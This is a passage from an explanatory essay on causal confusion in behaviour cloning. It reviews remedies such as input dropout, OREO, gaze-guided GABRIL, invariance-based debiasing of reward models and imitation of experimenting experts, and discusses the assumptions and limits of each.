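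Dropping a demonstration is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so curation, like active sampling, can't create missing cases or remove hidden confounding.

### Hiding inputs during training

Other remedies keep the same data but restrict how the model can use it. Dropout hides some inputs at random during training. Waymo's researchers used it to erase the car's past positions from half their examples. De Haan and colleagues tried a version of dropout on their planted cues. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but much less than their search did, and among the Atari games it helped only on UpNDown.

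Hiding the cue during training may fall short because the policy learns to manage without the cue only when it is hidden, and in use the cue is visible again. De Haan's network even receives a list of which inputs are hidden. With the faulty sensor, a network that fitted its training examples exactly would brake at alarms when the lamp was hidden, but would still never start braking when the lamp was visible.

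Wen and colleagues, who measured how much cloned policies copy their previous actions, tried to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. They trained a second network to recover that action from the features, and trained the policy to prevent it from doing so. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy can keep whatever it needs to predict the current action. The method assumes that any further information about the past is harmful. That seems reasonable for a car waiting at a light, but less so for a robot that has started to go left around an obstacle and should continue. Torne and colleagues did the opposite, and improved diffusion policies by training them to reproduce their past actions.

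OREO, the method that hides whole objects in Atari images, assumes that a good policy shouldn't depend too much on any one object. Hiding objects weakens the influence of a score display, but sometimes the right action does depend on one object, such as a traffic light. OREO also doesn't address cues that aren't objects, such as the camera's viewpoint.

### Following the expert's eyes

People tend to look at what they are using to make a decision. *GABRIL* uses eye-tracking recordings to train a policy whose internal activity is strongest where the expert looked in the image. The policy doesn't need the eye tracker after training. The researchers recorded people playing 15 Atari games and compared several methods, with and without the previous action drawn on the screen. The table gives the average improvement over plain cloning.

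| Method | Normal screen | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Dropout guided by gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL and gaze-guided dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL's advantage doubled when the cue was present, which suggests that gaze helped the policy ignore the cue. OREO's advantage stayed about the same, so OREO may mostly be a good general training method. Neither method completely removed the harm. Plain cloning did worse with the cue in all 15 games, and in 11 of them GABRIL with the cue still scored lower than plain cloning without it.

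The supporting proof assumes that the expert's gaze doesn't change when the misleading features change. But a lamp that lights up suddenly may well attract a glance, and the researchers accept that experts get distracted. The proof also covers only a policy whose features contain nothing but gaze information, which might be too little information to play well. Robustness doesn't ensure good play, since a policy that always takes the same action would also be perfectly robust.

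A more basic limitation is that gaze shows where the expert looked but not what the expert noticed there. When an expert picks the larger of two cubes, their gaze lands on the cubes but doesn't show whether they are choosing by size or colour. GABRIL also isn't designed for latching, where the misleading information comes from earlier frames.

The developer can't check any of these assumptions by collecting more of the same demonstrations. A restriction on the model helps because it adds something the recordings don't contain, and if it's wrong, more recordings won't correct it.

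### Keeping what stays the same across people

Differences between sources can replace some of this guesswork. If one input predicts the expert's action in the same way in every make of car, and another does so only in some, the first is more likely to be a real cause. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to people who label preference data.

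Each labeller's reward depends on a set of hidden features. One person may care about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and a friendly tone, so the features they share are accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among labellers and texts, unlimited data is enough to identify the shared features as a group. The proof assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of features.

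To conclude that the shared features are the right ones, we also have to assume that every labeller uses all the genuine qualities and that no misleading feature influences them all. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a cue everyone uses would look exactly like a real cause. The method would keep length if long answers impressed every labeller, and it would drop accuracy if even one labeller never checked the facts.

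They have another method for when the developer already suspects a particular cue, and this is the one they test. It learns a representation that is statistically independent of the cue and keeps everything else. If the cue is length, this could remove too much. Complete answers tend to be longer, so completeness isn't independent of length and would count as part of the bias under their definition.

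### Recordings of someone who experiments

With all these remedies, the developer has to fix the policy before anyone uses it. A policy that has learned how to experiment could also find out what causes what while it is in use.

Imagine a panel with five switches, one of which turns on a light. Which switch works differs from panel to panel. In the recordings, a person who doesn't know the wiring tries each switch once and then uses the one that worked. The fifth switch doesn't work in any of the recordings. A clone that has learned to go back to whichever switch worked can still handle a new panel where the fifth switch turns on the light.

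In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents purely by imitation on recordings of an expert that first experimented and then pursued a goal. The agents could discover and use causal links that had never appeared in training. In a more complex environment, written explanations helped the agents learn experimental strategies, even when the cues in the training data were perfectly confounded. Language models could also learn such a strategy from a few worked examples with explanations in the prompt.

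This limits the claim that passive data can't be enough. Richens and Everitt are still right that an agent can't learn a causal model that its data don't identify, and the recordings contain nothing about the wiring of a new panel. But the clone learns a procedure from the recordings, and when it follows that procedure, its own actions reveal the wiring.

The procedure isn't guaranteed to generalise. The rule "go back to whichever of the first four switches worked" fits the recordings just as well, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates from them.

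Who made the recordings also matters. A person who already knows the wiring presses the right switch immediately, and a clone of that person may treat its own first press as evidence about the wiring, like the latching clones in the five-armed bandit. A person who experiments chooses based on results that the learner can also see, as the UCB algorithm did in the games that a language model imitated successfully. Most demonstrations come from people who are good at the task, and they have little reason to experiment.

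Finally, mistakes must do little harm. A robot in a laboratory can safely press a switch to see what happens, but a car on a public road can't safely test whether an alarm is genuine by driving on.
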